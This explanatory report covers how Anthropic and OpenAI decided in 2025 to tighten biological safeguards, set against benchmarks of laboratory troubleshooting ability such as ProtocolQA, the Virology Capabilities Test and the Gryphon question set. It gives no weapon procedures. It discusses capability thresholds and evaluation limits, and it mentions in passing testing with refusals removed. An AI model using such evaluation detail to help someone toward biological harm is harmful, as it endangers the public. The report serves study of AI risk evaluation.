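# Laboratory troubleshooting help in AI developers' 2025 decisions to tighten biological safeguards

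## What the companies had to decide

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, test new models before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. Biological weapons are a central concern. Several companies have published policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold.

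In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of deployment and security measures that it had not applied to any earlier model. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks, and treated it as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry, a classification that triggers stronger safeguards under OpenAI's own rules. Neither company had established that its model needed the extra protection. Anthropic announced that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 did. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*,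 the press release for an international scientific review, multiple companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

### Some vocabulary from the laboratory bench

Troubleshooting help is advice, given in a back-and-forth exchange, about why a laboratory procedure failed and what to change. For example, a first-year student might measure the protein in a carton of milk by a common method, using a dye that turns bluer the more protein it meets. The student follows the one-page instructions, but two samples from the same carton give quite different readings, and the instructions don't explain why. A more experienced colleague asks how the student washed the glassware, hears that it was with washing-up liquid, and explains that traces of detergent can turn the dye blue on their own. The student rinses everything and tries again, gets better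 but still uneven readings, and comes back with another question.

The colleague's remark about detergent is also tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people rarely write down. It is easy to put into words, but the instructions left it out. The remaining unevenness occurs because the student draws liquid into the pipette too fast and traps air. Fixing this takes a steady thumb, which comes with practice. This is somatic tacit knowledge, which lies in the hands and senses and which people learn by doing. The colleague can describe the right movement, but the student may still be unable to make it.

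Anthropic and OpenAI define tacit knowledge differently. Anthropic's essay *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) counts as tacit both skills that are "difficult to verbalize", such as noticing the subtle visual cues of a reaction, and received wisdom missing from written protocols. OpenAI sorted its test questions by who would know the answer. Its tacit-knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, and its troubleshooting questions to anyone who has not tried the procedure in person. Both sets are multiple-choice, so every answer is something a person can put into words, and even a perfect score would provide little evidence about manual skill.

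Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. In this debate, a novice is someone with basic scientific training but no specialist laboratory experience, though each developer words it slightly differently. Models on public sale refuse many dangerous requests, which hides what they can do, so developers often test a helpful-only model, which is a version without the refusals. They do this on the assumption that some user will eventually get round the refusals or steal the model.

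### Why a conversation might matter more than a website

A lot of biological knowledge is already in libraries and online, so it is fair to ask what a chatbot adds. Anthropic began its answer by noting that people who once needed a printed manual moved on to searching the internet, and that some of them will now ask an AI. But the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and a website cannot respond when its reader gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. A sufficiently advanced model might point to the reliable source, supply know-how that is otherwise hard to find, and interpret the user's own data on the spot. In the milk example, a search returns every reason the dye might not behave as expected, while the colleague asks one question and picks out the reason that applies.

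*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the May release, describes the weapons-related processes that worried the company as requiring a lot of knowledge and skill and being prone to failure, often with one or more bottleneck steps. The biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted thought that most of AI's potential contribution would come from prolonged help over many exchanges, which implies that a single fact would add little.

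Modest help with each step of a procedure can greatly raise the chance of completing it. In a hypothetical ten-step procedure where any mistake spoils the result, a beginner with an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each step right would succeed about 11 per cent of the time. If advice raised that chance to 90 per cent for every step, the beginner would succeed about 35 per cent of the time.

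The main objection rests on the same arithmetic. If one of the ten steps requires manual skill, and the beginner succeeds at it one time in twenty regardless of advice, better advice on the other nine raises the overall chance of success from roughly 0.7 per cent to 1.9 per cent. The chance almost triples, but the beginner still nearly always fails. How much an assistant that can only give advice helps therefore depends on how much of the difficulty advice cannot remove, and in 2025 the companies did not know how much that was. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it was uncertain about the relative importance of hands-on skill and theoretical knowledge. Most of the experts it had surveyed thought tacit knowledge was important, while some suspected that people overstate it as a barrier.

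The comparison with a helpful colleague also somewhat overstates how much the model can help. A colleague can look at the bench, while a model has only what the novice types or photographs. A novice who does not know which details matter may leave out the one that explains the failure. The model's advice can also be wrong. Specialists who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI found errors that could set even semi-experienced people back by months. These limits do not refute Anthropic's argument. The company placed the subject among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and claimed only that the route to harm was plausible enough to test and guard against.

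### Two thresholds side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force when Opus 4 came out, sets a threshold called CBRN-3. A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help they would not otherwise have had, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described this threshold more briefly as "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training".

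| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of help | "significantly assist" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Who receives it | People with a basic STEM background and no specialist expertise at the start | Anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" |
| What it leads to | Obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
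| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| Time and money | Funding and up to one year | No figure |
| Scale of harm | No figure | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

The two texts look similar at first, and both leave much undefined, including the amount of help. They use the words "significantly" and "meaningful" without giving quantities. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of particular capabilities that would prompt stronger measures, but it treats the list as sensitive and plans to share it only with bodies such as government AI institutes, so the public cannot check a model against it. Anthropic did commit to figures for one exercise, in which volunteers drafted plans on paper. A fivefold uplift would mean significant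 additional risk, and an uplift of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable. These figures for written plans do not convert into a chance of success in a laboratory, where, as the ten-step example showed, a large multiple of a very small chance is still small.

Comparing each new model with what people could use in a fixed past year lets a company measure the total rise across releases. If the baseline were whatever was available the month before, including the company's own previous model, every release would count as a small step and the total would never register. Anthropic gave much the same reason, saying it wanted to know how much risk the current generation of models creates, but conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice. A control group cannot be given the internet as it was in 2023, so Anthropic used the ordinary internet in its trials, on the ground that this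 is the alternative people can most easily reach. The choice of year also affects whether the baseline includes chatbots. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so OpenAI's 2021 baseline contains no chatbot of that kind, while "2023-level online resources" might or might not include one.

The companies also had to decide which stages of the work a model's help must cover. Anthropic's policy has two wordings. In the main table, the help is to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while in the appendix of detailed definitions it is help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. With "and", a model has to be useful along the entire path. With "or", strong help at a single stage is enough, so a model that was excellent at troubleshooting but useless at every other stage could cross the threshold. Anthropic used both versions again in its report on the May release. OpenAI's threshold mentions only creating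 a threat, although its tests cover five stages from the first idea to release. However, the threshold requires a model to "enable" a novice, which is more demanding than assisting one. A model can assist someone who goes on to fail, but enabling a novice to make something ordinarily means bringing them to the point of success.

In May 2025, Anthropic had to judge Opus 4 against wording that it has since tightened. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the corresponding threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons, keeps the "and", and adds that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

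### Ruling out and ruling in

Anthropic uses two kinds of test to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. A rule-out test aims to show that the model is below the threshold by checking for an ability that any dangerous model would need. A rule-in test aims to show that the model has crossed it. This requires consistent, reliable performance at a higher level and typically involves a trial with human participants, which makes the test much harder to run. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. One set of long virology tasks serves both purposes. A score under 50 per cent rules the model out, a score over 80 per cent rules it in, and anything between calls for more evaluation.

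A rule-out test relies on the fact that a model that cannot explain a basic technique will not guide a novice through it. Passing the test proves little, because a model that can explain the technique may still be no use to a novice in the laboratory. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and each pass removes a reason to think the model is safe without showing that it is dangerous. A company may be unable to establish either for some time, because rule-in trials are slow. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. In its report on the May release, Anthropic said that the closer models come to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine their status.

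Anthropic had decided in advance to place the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. To keep a model under ASL-2, its baseline protections, the company must make a positive case that the model is far enough below the capability threshold. It must identify the most likely and consequential routes to harm and produce strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. It must also show that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker cannot elicit those skills, even from a version of the model without refusals, and informally forecast how much results might improve before the next round of testing. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case succeeds. If it does not, Anthropic "will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" by applying ASL-3 and checking that ASL-4, the next level up, is unnecessary.

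The rule requires a model to be far enough below the threshold because a model that tests just under it could cross it later. A company tests a model once or a few times, and people then use it for months. During that time, users find better ways to prompt it and connect it to other software, customers may train it further, and a thief may copy it. The margin allows for these changes, though Anthropic noted that their effects are very difficult to estimate. In a footnote, it also foresaw a "substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but the company would still be unable to rule out the risk. Claude Opus 4 was in this position, but Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released alongside it, was not and stayed under ASL-2.

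Anthropic described its decision on Opus 4 as precautionary, noting that its policy allows it to use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. But according to the same announcement, the policy also requires the higher standard whenever the company has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic acted voluntarily when it began preparing the protections early, after its previous model. Once it concluded that it could not rule out the risk from Opus 4, its policy allowed it to release the model only under the higher standard. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the decision should depend on whether a developer can rule out a risk, rather than whether it can confirm one.

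OpenAI had no equivalent default. Under its framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group weighs test results together with everything else it knows. The group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI did promise to begin work on safeguards once a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal finding, but the framework has no stated rule for a release date that arrives while the finding is still open. The July precaution therefore relied more on judgement than on a rule, and an outsider would have had a harder time showing a breach if OpenAI had decided the other way. Anthropic's rule is firmer, but it still leaves room for judgement because Anthropic decides what "sufficiently far" means.

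Anthropic changed the firmer rule in its 2026 policy, which is no longer organised mainly around safety levels. The company now plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing a model. This shifts what a developer has to prove from what the model can do to how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.

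### Which mistake costs more

A company in this position can err by burdening a harmless model with safeguards or by releasing a dangerous one without them.

The first mistake burdens both the companies and legitimate users. Anthropic called it inevitable that its filters would sometimes block legitimate requests, and running the filters takes extra computing power. The company estimated that meeting the ASL-3 security standard takes roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. The users affected include students and scientists whose work resembles the work that worries the companies. OpenAI listed wet-lab troubleshooting, meaning advice on hands-on experiments, among the things that can be risky in the wrong hands. It chose to give the general public high-level explanations while holding back the kind of detail that the student with the uneven readings wanted. But a company can reverse this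 mistake. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen or remove the ASL-3 measures if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Nobody can reverse a biological attack, and a virus can spread far beyond its first target. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The company chose not to wait and see whether an attack happened before setting a level of protection. An OpenAI executive told Axios, in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), that the safeguards would need something like "near perfection".

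Safeguards are worth having when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that an unprotected model leads to a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, *r* is the share of that risk the safeguards remove, *H* is the harm of the disaster, and *C* is the full cost of the safeguards. With invented figures of 100 billion dollars for the harm, one half for the share removed and 50 million dollars for the cost, the break-even probability is one in a thousand. Safeguards can therefore make sense before a company has proved that a model is dangerous, or even thinks it probably is.

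Taken alone, though, the inequality would justify almost any restriction at almost any probability above zero if *H* is large enough, even for old and weak models. Rule-out tests limit this by giving a company grounds for treating *p* as negligible for a model like Sonnet 4. *r* depends partly on other companies. If a rival offers an equally capable model without protection, a determined user can go there, and the first company's safeguards prevent less. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies each allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided the company openly acknowledged doing so. *C* includes delays to vaccine and drug research, which are much harder to quantify than computing time. People who accept the inequality can still disagree about the decisions of 2025 if they put different values on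 *p*, and the evidence for *p* came largely from tests that are better at ruling out danger than at confirming it.

### The main decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

- February: Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, judging it far enough below the threshold.
- 31 March: Anthropic adds a higher weapons threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help state programmes.
- 15 April: OpenAI publishes the second version of its Preparedness Framework, with the High threshold quoted above.
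- 14 May: Anthropic narrows the ASL-3 security standard, leaving out sophisticated and state-compromised insiders.
- May: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.
- 18 June: OpenAI announces that it expects coming models to reach High capability in biology, and places its current model o3 below that level.
- 17 July: OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent and treats it as High capability.
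- August: Anthropic updates its model in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum* and keeps the ASL-3 protections.
- 7 August: OpenAI releases GPT-5 and treats its reasoning version as High capability.
- 29 September: Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3.

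## Testing whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work

Developers mostly tested whether a model could troubleshoot by giving it written problems with known answers. A company can repeat these tests on every new model, which it can't easily do with a trial involving people. But a score is hard to interpret until people with the right training have answered the same questions, so most of these tests come with a human baseline. Anthropic and OpenAI used four sets of troubleshooting questions between them in 2025. The baselines differed in who the people were, what form of question they answered, and which of their scores the company chose for comparison.

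### Planted errors in published protocols

In 2024 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, released LAB-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions on the everyday work of research biologists. Its troubleshooting section is ProtocolQA. The question writers took published laboratory protocols, introduced a mistake or removed a detail, and described the result of following the faulty version. The test-taker picks the change that would fix the problem. In the milk example, a question writer might delete the step of rinsing the glassware, describe protein readings that are too high, and offer "rinse with distilled water" alongside several less useful remedies.

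Human experts with a search engine got about 79 per cent of the original questions right. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024, got 81 per cent. OpenAI still cited ProtocolQA and two other multiple-choice tests to support its view that the model could not replace hands-on skill. An employee of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had funded LAB-Bench, objected the following month in a blog post, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. The employee argued that a test can show that a model is unable to help a novice only if the test is clearly easier than giving that help and the model clearly fails it. ProtocolQA probably met the first condition, but o1-preview did not clearly fail it, having done about as well as the experts.

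OpenAI also made a harder version by taking 108 of the questions, removing the answer options and requiring a short written answer. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience sat this test. The median scientist scored 42 per cent, and OpenAI gave their "consensus" score as 54 per cent. Different people took the two versions, so the drop from 79 to 42 per cent doesn't cleanly measure the effect of removing the options, but it is large enough to suggest that the options had made the questions much easier. Test-takers who are given a list of remedies only have to recognise the right diagnosis in it, and a novice at the bench has no such list.

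No model in OpenAI's July 2025 comparison scored as high as the median scientist on the written version. An earlier chart had shown o3, OpenAI's leading model that spring, scoring 43 per cent with a web browser, one point above the median. OpenAI lowered the figure after doing more to remove contamination, which occurs when a model finds an answer online instead of working it out. Because o3's earlier score was so close to the median, this correction was enough to change whether the model counted as better than a typical expert.

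Anthropic kept the multiple-choice format. It tested Claude Opus 4 on four LAB-Bench tasks, covering protocols, figures, DNA sequences and cloning workflows, and set its threshold at human level on all four. Anthropic found that Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on three of them, including protocols, the task closest to troubleshooting. The model missed the threshold because it fell well short on interpreting figures.

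### Questions for people who have done the work

OpenAI developed its tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting set with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The set has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. OpenAI has never published the questions, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions are sound or concern details that matter.

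At first OpenAI did not publish a human score either, so when it reported 66.7 per cent for GPT-4o and 69.1 per cent for a nearly finished o1-preview in 2024, readers could not tell whether these were good results. The Open Philanthropy author pointed out that well-known multiple-choice tests contain many faulty questions. In one, only 43 per cent of the virology questions were free of errors. If the Gryphon set had similar problems, 69 per cent might have been the best an expert could do.

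OpenAI later published three expert baselines. Its system card for o1, the successor to o1-preview, gave a median expert score of 57 per cent and a consensus score of 80 per cent, based on the experts' most common answer to each question. The 2025 card for ChatGPT agent added a score of 63 per cent for the 80th-percentile expert, who outscores four in five colleagues. A group's consensus usually scores higher than its members do because individuals make different mistakes, many of which the majority outvotes.

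Small differences in score mean little on a test of only 60 questions. The median expert's 57 per cent is about 34 correct answers, the 80th percentile is about 38, and the consensus is 48, so only about four questions separate the median expert from one at the 80th percentile. On a different set of 60 similar questions, an expert who scored 63 per cent could easily have scored six percentage points higher or lower by chance. The gap of about ten questions between the 80th percentile and the consensus is harder to attribute to chance.

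### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025 with partners including the Center for AI Safety. Its questions come from problems virologists had encountered in their own laboratories. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 specialists contributed more than 500 questions. SecureBio required contributors to have at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged almost six years. It recruited many of them at a virology conference.

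Other specialists reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with web access and removed those they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text alone. The questions cover methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses, and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

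Each question describes an experiment, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio recommends following the description with four to ten statements, from which the test-taker must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. A test-taker who selects three true statements but misses a fourth gets no credit. In the milk example, the statements might be that leftover detergent could explain the high reading, that the dye had expired, and that trapped air could explain why the samples differ.

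For the human baseline, 36 virologists with internet access answered questions that SecureBio had matched to their stated specialties. They averaged 22.1 per cent. Much of the reason for this low score is the scoring rule, which gives credit only when every statement in a question is judged correctly. If every question had five statements and a virologist judged each one correctly 74 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, the virologist would get the whole question right about 22 per cent of the time (0.74⁵). Someone guessing at random would do so about 3 per cent of the time.

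OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the full test. It beat 34 of the 36 virologists (94 per cent) on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 per cent, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6 per cent. The Center for AI Safety reported in its *AI Safety Newsletter #52* that all but one of the leading models had outperformed the experts. In the five-statement example, a model that judged 85 per cent of the statements correctly would score about 44 per cent. A model can therefore score twice as high with a much smaller advantage on each statement, although real questions vary in length and their statements are not independent.

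SecureBio had not expected individual virologists to do so poorly, and attributed the result to how it had produced the answers. Each answer represents what a few virologists agreed on, which a single virologist is not very good at predicting. A model trained on papers, patents and online forums has absorbed something like the combined opinion of the field, so the VCT compares a model with individuals on questions that favour collective knowledge. OpenAI's 80 per cent on the Gryphon set is a group's score and sets a harder standard. SecureBio also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and began to consider how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable guide.

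### Why the same test has baselines of 22 and 40 per cent

In its July 2025 system card, OpenAI also used virology questions from SecureBio but gave the average human score as 40 per cent, nearly double SecureBio's own figure. The difference most likely comes from the form of the questions. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, described three versions of the VCT, in which test-takers choose one correct answer, select all the correct answers, or write a reply for someone to mark. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) noted that SecureBio's virologists had taken the select-all version, which was also the hardest for models. OpenAI's card describes its version only as multiple choice.

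This explanation is an inference, because OpenAI did not say where the 40 per cent came from. OpenAI also used 350 questions, while the published test has 322, so some of the difference may come from which questions were selected or who answered them.

OpenAI's later practice supports the explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the 322-question test with select-all scoring and replaces the 40 per cent average with a threshold of 31 per cent. This figure comes from SecureBio's data, in which the 78th-percentile virologist scored 30.8 per cent. The new threshold is therefore lower than the old average even though it represents a better expert. *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card for one of OpenAI's science models, also renames the test "Multi-Select Virology Troubleshooting".

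Putting the two human baselines on one chart would therefore be misleading. Next to OpenAI's 40 per cent baseline, o3's 43.8 per cent on the select-all test would look only slightly better than human performance, although it was roughly double the human average on the same form of question.

### One model, three results

In July 2025 OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on three of these sets. It scored above the human baseline on one, below the human baseline on another, and between two baselines on the third.

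| Test in OpenAI's version | Form of question | Human scores | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology questions | 350 multiple-choice questions, with images | Average 40% | Above the average |
| ProtocolQA | 108 short written answers | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Below both |
| Gryphon set | 60 multiple-choice questions | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two |

The agent outscored experts on the virology test but scored below them on ProtocolQA. These results don't show whether it is better than experts at troubleshooting overall, because the subject, question form and choice of human score all change from row to row of the table. The agent did worst where it had to produce a remedy unprompted, which might be a real weakness. But the people in the ProtocolQA baseline also did poorly, and even their consensus reached only 54 per cent.

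The baselines are also ambiguous. In 2025 OpenAI described 54 per cent on ProtocolQA as the consensus of its experts, but in the 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra it described the same number as the score of the 80th-percentile expert. The two scores could coincide, but OpenAI gave no explanation, so it is unclear whether a model scoring above 54 per cent would have beaten the experts' consensus or only most of the individual experts.

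Web access helped more on some tests than on others. OpenAI saw some benefit from browsing on the Gryphon set, which suggests that a persistent search can find part of what OpenAI calls tacit knowledge online. By contrast, SecureBio staff gave ChatGPT agent 15 VCT virology questions that o3 usually failed, and the agent failed them too, even though it could search the web. The sample is small, but the result fits SecureBio's claim that it removed questions people could answer by looking things up.

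### Models had passed the baseline long before the safeguards

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on the VCT. SecureBio learned this only later, when it ran older models on the finished test. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored three quarters of the virologists. By the time Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, models had been able to outscore the median virologist on the test for more than a year.

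Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which AI companies share safety tests, Anthropic had access to the VCT before it was public. Working with specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, it collected human scores on a subset of the questions and found that people did well only within their own narrow fields. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, reports that both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had surpassed the human baseline. Anthropic kept both models under ASL-2 and cautioned that some routes to a weapon need specialised skill or tacit knowledge that standard biology tests don't cover.

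In May, Anthropic adopted SecureBio's 22.1 per cent as its threshold. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both exceeded it, although Sonnet 4 scored below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic applied ASL-3 only to Opus 4. Similarly, every model in OpenAI's July comparison scored above the 40 per cent baseline, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not treated as having High capability. ChatGPT agent did no better on these questions than the earlier models, but OpenAI applied the stronger safeguards only to it.

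Exceeding the human baseline on SecureBio's questions therefore did not trigger safeguards at either company. The results also do not account for why the companies tightened safeguards for some models and not others, since models in both groups had exceeded the baseline. Both companies also weighed other evidence, including expert testing and, at Anthropic, a trial in which people drafted plans.

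### What written questions leave out

Ho and Berg doubted that ProtocolQA's planted errors resemble the ones people make. They also noted that someone attempting the work could get the correct protocol, so the ability to fix a copy with planted errors might not matter much. In the milk example, comparing two versions of the instructions would not have revealed the detergent or the trapped air. Ho and Berg found the VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench, partly because it aims to test practical knowledge that published protocols omit.

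Test developers have since moved towards errors that happen in practice. OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, in which a model must find and fix real-world errors in expert-written protocols that depend on tacit knowledge. Benchling, a laboratory software company, built a test from changes scientists had made to published protocols. *K-Bench* (2026), which presents a test based on scientists' requests to AI systems, notes that such tests are harder to score because real work rarely has a single clean answer. In ProtocolQA, by contrast, the errors are artificial, so there is no doubt about what is wrong.

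Questions written by experts give the model help that a novice might not. A virologist describing a failed experiment has already noticed which details matter and knows what to call them, while a novice may not have got that far. The select-all format also helps the model by supplying possible explanations. SecureBio accepted that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but replied that manuals, tutorials and the AI models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck. It said the VCT covers the problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced guidance.

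That reply is reasonable for a beginner who can describe the problem, but less so for one who forgets to mention the washing-up liquid. A good troubleshooter would ask about the glassware, but these tests give no credit for good questions because the model receives the whole case at once. They therefore leave out much of the back-and-forth that made the companies worry about troubleshooting. The scores could be too high if models do badly with poor descriptions, or too low if a second or third exchange would have corrected a wrong first answer.

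Nobody taking these tests handles any materials, so the tests don't measure somatic tacit knowledge, or manual skill. Ho and Berg acknowledged this gap but thought sceptics somewhat overstated the importance of manual skill, since virologists discussing the risks do not single it out as the main barrier. They also argued that high scores should change the minds of people who see tacit knowledge in general as the obstacle, because a good deal of it is not physical. SecureBio's account of the VCT supports this argument, because virologists often get unstuck by showing colleagues a picture and describing what they have tried, and the advice they receive can be put into words.

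This is a good answer to the claim that models cannot supply any tacit knowledge. But troubleshooting help does not remove a step that depends on practised manual skill, such as the hardest step in the earlier ten-step example.

Some evidence also suggests that tests with similar aims measure different things. In a comment on the Open Philanthropy employee's post, the developer of BioLP-bench, another test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, compared the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. Their ProtocolQA scores were similar, at 48 and 53 per cent, but they scored 7.1 and 17 per cent on BioLP-bench. The post's author replied that BioLP-bench might just be harder, since experts and o1-preview had both scored about half as much on it as on ProtocolQA. Greater difficulty would explain why both models scored lower, but not so easily why Claude's score fell much further than GPT-4o's.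 This makes it risky to treat any single score as a measure of troubleshooting ability.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for assessments with clear controls and realistic conditions. SecureBio agrees that experiments comparing people with and without AI would provide the best evidence. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends question-and-answer tests as weaker but still useful evidence. As with any rule-out test, a low score is more informative than a high one. The later trials with people directly test whether a novice would succeed.

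### Scores in 2026

Anthropic described the VCT as saturated in May 2025 because even its previous model had exceeded the human baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score was then 43.8 per cent and they considered it implausible that faulty questions accounted for the rest. The two sides used "saturated" differently. The test was no longer useful for Anthropic's rule-out threshold, which every new model would exceed, but it could still track improvement because scores had plenty of room to rise.

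Scores have continued to rise. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 per cent and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54 per cent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and also beat every human expert on SecureBio's three other knowledge tests. OpenAI reported 55.78 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September, 12 points above o3's result 17 months earlier.

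ProtocolQA scores have shown no comparable rise. Astra scored 41.36 per cent on the written version, close to the 43 per cent that OpenAI had first reported for o3 and below the 54 per cent threshold. OpenAI found that Astra exceeded its thresholds on all three of its other troubleshooting tests, including the one with real-world errors. Models may have hardly improved at repairing planted mistakes. But ambiguous questions or strict marking could also be limiting how high anyone can score, which would help explain why the scientists scored so poorly.

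Refusals now complicate the scores too. OpenAI tested Astra with its trained refusals, and the model declined a large share of the Gryphon questions. Its raw score was 63.33 per cent, or 38 out of 60, almost exactly matching the 80th-percentile expert. OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct for an upper limit of 90 per cent, which put Astra above the expert consensus score of 80 per cent. That limit includes 16 questions that the model did not fully answer. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of its corrected scores, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or about 86 per cent. That method can also mislead if a model refuses the hardest questions most often. OpenAI said two of its troubleshooting tests may now be saturated and that it was considering retiring them.

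## Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In February 2025 Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below the threshold to stay under ASL-2. In May it concluded that it could not make the same judgment about Claude Opus 4. Troubleshooting scores do not explain the difference, because both models had passed the virologists' baseline. Several other results also barely changed in those three months.

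### February: Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays under ASL-2

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous abilities, and a second internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticises its report. Because Anthropic found the first results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet complicated, the two teams went through several rounds of testing and criticism. They tested six versions of the model and gave the company's leaders the highest score any version achieved.

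The results conflicted. The model matched or beat people on several automated biology tests, and novices wrote better plans with it than without it. But even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice, and some of the experts who questioned the model thought it made too many critical errors to help anyone complete a whole project. Anthropic also doubted that high test scores would carry over to real work, partly because the tests don't measure tacit knowledge.

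In March, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) stated this conclusion more bluntly, saying that the company's models "cannot reliably guide a novice malicious actor through key practical steps". It also said they were getting closer to the threshold. In February, Anthropic had already warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

Anthropic explained in its report on the May release that, after the February launch, it had decided to put the stronger ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them running before they were required, and it expected to need practice in refining them. It had therefore chosen ASL-3 for Opus 4 before it had the May results. Those results still determined whether the policy required the protections, whether Opus 4 needed the next level up,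 and whether the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 could do without them.

A change of mind about tacit knowledge cannot explain the May decision either. Anthropic reported in May that some experts doubted the importance of tacit knowledge, but it had already reported those doubts, in nearly the same words, in the February system card.

### The planning trial

The main new evidence came from a trial in which participants wrote detailed plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic hired them through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor. Each group had 8 to 10 people, who worked for up to two days. The control group used ordinary internet resources. The other groups also had Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed, along with the models' longer reasoning mode and a web research tool. Participants could use any software they liked, but nobody coached them in it. Deloitte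 graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

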